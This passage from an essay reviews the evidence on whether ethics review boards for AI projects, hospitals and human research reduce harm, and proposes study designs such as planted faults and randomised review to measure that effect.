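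The same letter describes one case that went further. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while filling in the statement that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel voluntarily. This led to a new framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

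### What researchers change once reviewers have no hold over them

Stanford's panel had influence partly because it held up the money. A much larger study looked at what happens when reviewers lose that kind of power. At ICLR, the machine-learning conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, collected 47,893 submissions to the conference and found 2,498 with such a flag. Of these, 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for versions that the authors had since made public elsewhere, and matched 446. They then compared each new version with the old one to see what had become of the reviewer's concern:

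| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

For 76 included papers, the researchers had removed identifying details from their data, obtained consent, added safety tests or restricted who could use what they released.

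Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to interviews but only three agreed, so the study offers little evidence about why authors did this. One of the three described reviewing as mostly a way "to filter out papers".

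The 17 per cent figure could overstate or understate the flags' effect. Some authors would have changed their methods anyway, and the study has no comparison with unflagged papers. But it also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of the criticism, and the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have fixed problems before publication.

The 17 per cent can't be compared directly with Stanford's 58, because the Stanford researchers said whether they felt a review had influenced them, while the conference study looked for visible changes in the work. The difference in timing probably matters, though, because conference reviewers see a paper after its authors have collected their data and run most of their experiments. One Stanford interviewee said the panel's concerns might have changed the project if the data hadn't already been collected.

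Nishi and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that authors tell the next conference they submit to, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. A company could likewise require a team to attach previous objections when it resubmits a product or when another department takes the product over. A review body that imposes conditions should also check later whether they were met, since teams may not keep their promises after approval.

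### Hospitals and public agencies

Hospitals have some of the most developed review programmes, but much of what they report is their activity rather than its effects. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* announced that staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple scoring rules that doctors have agreed among themselves. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that Duke's programme had begun adding models in January 2021 and was managing 52. A full register is necessary for good oversight, because nobody can review or recall a tool they don't know about. But the number of models under management doesn't show whether reviewers greatly improved them or whether they were already good and needed no help.

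*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports another large health system's decisions about nine applications, including tools for sepsis and for the risk of falls. It lists ten "successful deployments", two "successful retirements" and one "successful non-deployment". In both retirements, the hospital no longer needed the tool; the tool had not failed. The tool that the health system decided not to deploy is the most likely case of prevented harm. The paper calls all 13 decisions successful, but this means only that the process reached a decision each time.

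Before a tool is launched, data scientists at Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, simulate how much good it could do given what staff have time to act on, project the costs and arrange an ethics assessment. Of the first six tools they reported on, two went forward to planning and implementation. The ethics team interviews eight to ten people about each tool and consults a trained panel of patients, according to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. A simulation made before launch is one of the few records of what reviewers expected, so it becomes much more valuable if someone later compares it with the results. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* reports that Stanford has been working on ways to evaluate tools once they are live.

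Many hospitals do less than this. Hussein and colleagues write that most US hospitals use predictive models, but that only about two-thirds of those hospitals check the models for accuracy and half for bias. A survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in 2025 and based on answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023, found somewhat lower shares: 61 per cent had tested models on their own patients for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to do these tests. If their patients also suffer less harm from AI, the reason may be the testing or something else the hospitals could afford, such as more nurses.

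Published guidance gives hospitals little help with measuring results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for introducing AI into clinics. Of these, 84 per cent covered planning, but only 24 per cent covered improvement after deployment.

The evidence from public agencies is more scattered. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) combined 21 studies, nine of them from Scandinavia, of how public bodies put responsible AI into practice. Measures inside the organisation, such as ethics boards, new roles and staff training, improved accountability in nine cases and left or created accountability gaps in 16. An employment service made its system fairer through quarterly checks led by experts. In Finland, an ethics board for a national programme called AuroraAI brought different disciplines together and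 supported the use of anonymised data, but it had less influence because it was set up late. These figures count themes in other researchers' case studies and do not measure the size of an effect. They suggest that the same measure can help in one agency and fail in another, depending on whether staff understand the system and whether anyone has clear authority over it.

### Evidence from research ethics boards

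Institutional review boards, which approve research on people, have a much longer history. US law has required them since the 1970s, after the public learned that health officials had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study. Researchers have therefore had half a century to show whether expert review prevents harm in this field.

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 empirical studies of American research ethics boards. Most of the studies described who sat on the boards, how they worked and how much their decisions varied. Few examined how well the boards protected participants, and Abbott and Grady called for research on this. Hadley and colleagues cite this review but write that such boards "have been proven to better ensure the safety of human subjects", which goes well beyond the review's findings.

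In 2015, Stuart Nicholls and colleagues found nearly 200 studies of ethics review, but no agreed way to judge whether a board was doing its job well. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, still recommended that regulators bring people together to work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

The studies do show that boards are inconsistent. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 how 43 sites of the US veterans' health service handled the same observational study. One exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full one, and one rejected it. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time. The sites can't all have been right, but the comparison doesn't show which were wrong.

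In 2009, the GAO tested three commercial ethics review boards by sending them a proposal for a human trial from a medical device company it had invented. The product, also invented, was a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. Two boards rejected the proposal with scathing criticism, and the third approved it unanimously. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards approve trials they should reject, but the GAO knew the right decision in advance, which is true of almost no other study of ethics review.

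Prevented harm is as hard to measure for AI review as it is for research boards, and there is no obvious reason why panels that judge software should be more consistent than panels that judge clinical trials. But the two kinds of review also differ in large ways. A research board reviews a written plan for a study that participants can refuse to join. Applicants for housing can't opt out of the council's ranking tool, and the tool may change after approval. Research boards are also told to ignore many of the long-range effects that an AI review body exists to consider.

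Research review boards may have helped to reduce harm. Abuses on the scale of the Tuskegee syphilis study seem to have become much rarer in the United States since the boards were introduced. But rules on consent, the law and public attitudes changed in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the boards.

### What each kind of study can show

None of the studies of AI review described here compares the harm done with and without it. They still differ in how much they can establish. The table below starts with the weakest evidence about harm and ends with the strongest:

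| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of reviews | Bedoya and colleagues | That the review body is active | Reviewers who approve everything get the same count |
| Opinions of those involved | Bernstein and colleagues | What people believe changed, and why | Sceptics may not reply, and people may misjudge what influenced them |
| Comparing a project before and after review | Nishi and colleagues | Whether the work itself changed | It might have changed anyway |
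| A case traced from objection to outcome | The weapons tool shelved by West Midlands Police | How review prevented a particular harm | People may publish only the successes |
| Planted faults | The GAO's invented gel | What share of known faults reviewers find | Managers may ignore what reviewers find |
| Phased introduction | A hospital group that starts review one department at a time | Whether harm falls where review begins | Few departments, and improvements spread between them |
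| Random assignment | The pollution audits in Gujarat | How much difference the review made | The result may not hold for other kinds of system |

A traced case such as the West Midlands tool can be persuasive, but it can't show how often expert review reduces harm. It can also be hard to tell why an organisation changed its plans. Axon, for example, halted its drone after both a public outcry and its board's advice.

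### Planting faults

The cheapest useful study is probably to plant faults in proposals and see whether reviewers find them, which a single organisation can do. Someone outside the review body writes proposals with known flaws, such as test data that omits wheelchair users or an accuracy figure based on the wrong definition of sepsis, and mixes them with real ones. A senior official knows which proposals are invented and makes sure that none goes into use. Some of the invented proposals should be sound, because reviewers who object to everything would otherwise appear to be good at finding faults.

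In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of several papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, a reviewer found about three of the nine errors, and a short training course made little difference. The reviewers worked alone, so a mixed panel should do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts notice most of what is wrong.

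A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many faults a panel would catch. If a panel finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. If it finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 69 per cent. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. The best source is probably systems whose harms were discovered after launch, disguised well enough that reviewers don't recognise them.

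An organisation can also estimate how many faults its reviewers miss in a real proposal by giving it to two panels that don't confer. Suppose one panel finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second panel found half of the first panel's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the panels found 25, so both missed roughly five. If the panels tend to miss the same faults, the real number is higher.

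Another way to assess expert review is to compare the experts' list of issues with the project team's own. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme required applicants to declare the ethical issues in their proposals before outside experts screened them, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains. A review body that keeps both lists can count the issues that only its experts identified.

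### Introducing review in phases

An organisation setting up a review body rarely has enough reviewers to start in every department at once. If it chooses the order at random, it can compare the departments under review with those still waiting.

Suppose a hospital group introduces expert review in six of its 12 departments first. Beforehand, those six have 30 serious AI incidents a quarter between them, and so do the other six. Later, when only the first six have review, they have 18 incidents and the others have 24. Incidents fell by 12 with review and by six without it, perhaps because a vendor had improved its software, so the better estimate is that review prevented six incidents, not the 12 suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison. With numbers this small, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance, and the hospital group would need more departments or a longer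 wait to be confident.

The order in which departments start review has to be random because managers would otherwise start with the keenest departments or the most troubled ones. All 12 departments need to detect incidents the same way from the beginning, or better reporting will look like more harm. The study may also underestimate the benefit of review if that benefit spreads between departments. For example, if reviewers in the first six departments get a vendor to fix a shared tool, patients in the other six benefit too.

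### Assigning light or full review at random

A study of whether expert review reduces harm could take medium-risk proposals, for which reviewers don't know whether a full review is worth the effort, and randomly assign each to a light or a full review. Every high-risk proposal would still get a full review, because few people would accept a study that left dangerous systems unexamined. Reviewers can't examine every proposal fully in any case, and choosing at random which medium-risk proposals get a full review is at least as fair as choosing by order of arrival.

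Serious harm will be too rare to count in a study that assigns some proposals to light review and others to full review, so the study should measure a more common outcome that is closely related to harm. An auditor who doesn't know which review each system had could examine all of them after a year and record the serious faults. If 20 per cent of systems have such faults after a light review and 10 per cent after a full one, a study with about 200 systems in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should count every proposal in its assigned group, including any that the team withdrew, because review prevents harm partly by getting bad systems withdrawn. They should also record delays and useful systems that never launched.

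If teams learn their assignment only after submitting the proposal, the comparison measures only what the reviewers contribute. If they know from the start, it also measures the effect of expecting a full review, which could make teams more careful or lead them to leave the checking to the reviewers.

Few organisations have 400 proposals of moderate risk, so several would have to pool theirs and agree on what counts as a serious fault. US federal agencies are well placed to do this because they already classify thousands of AI uses under a common definition, and their inventories should contain enough borderline cases.
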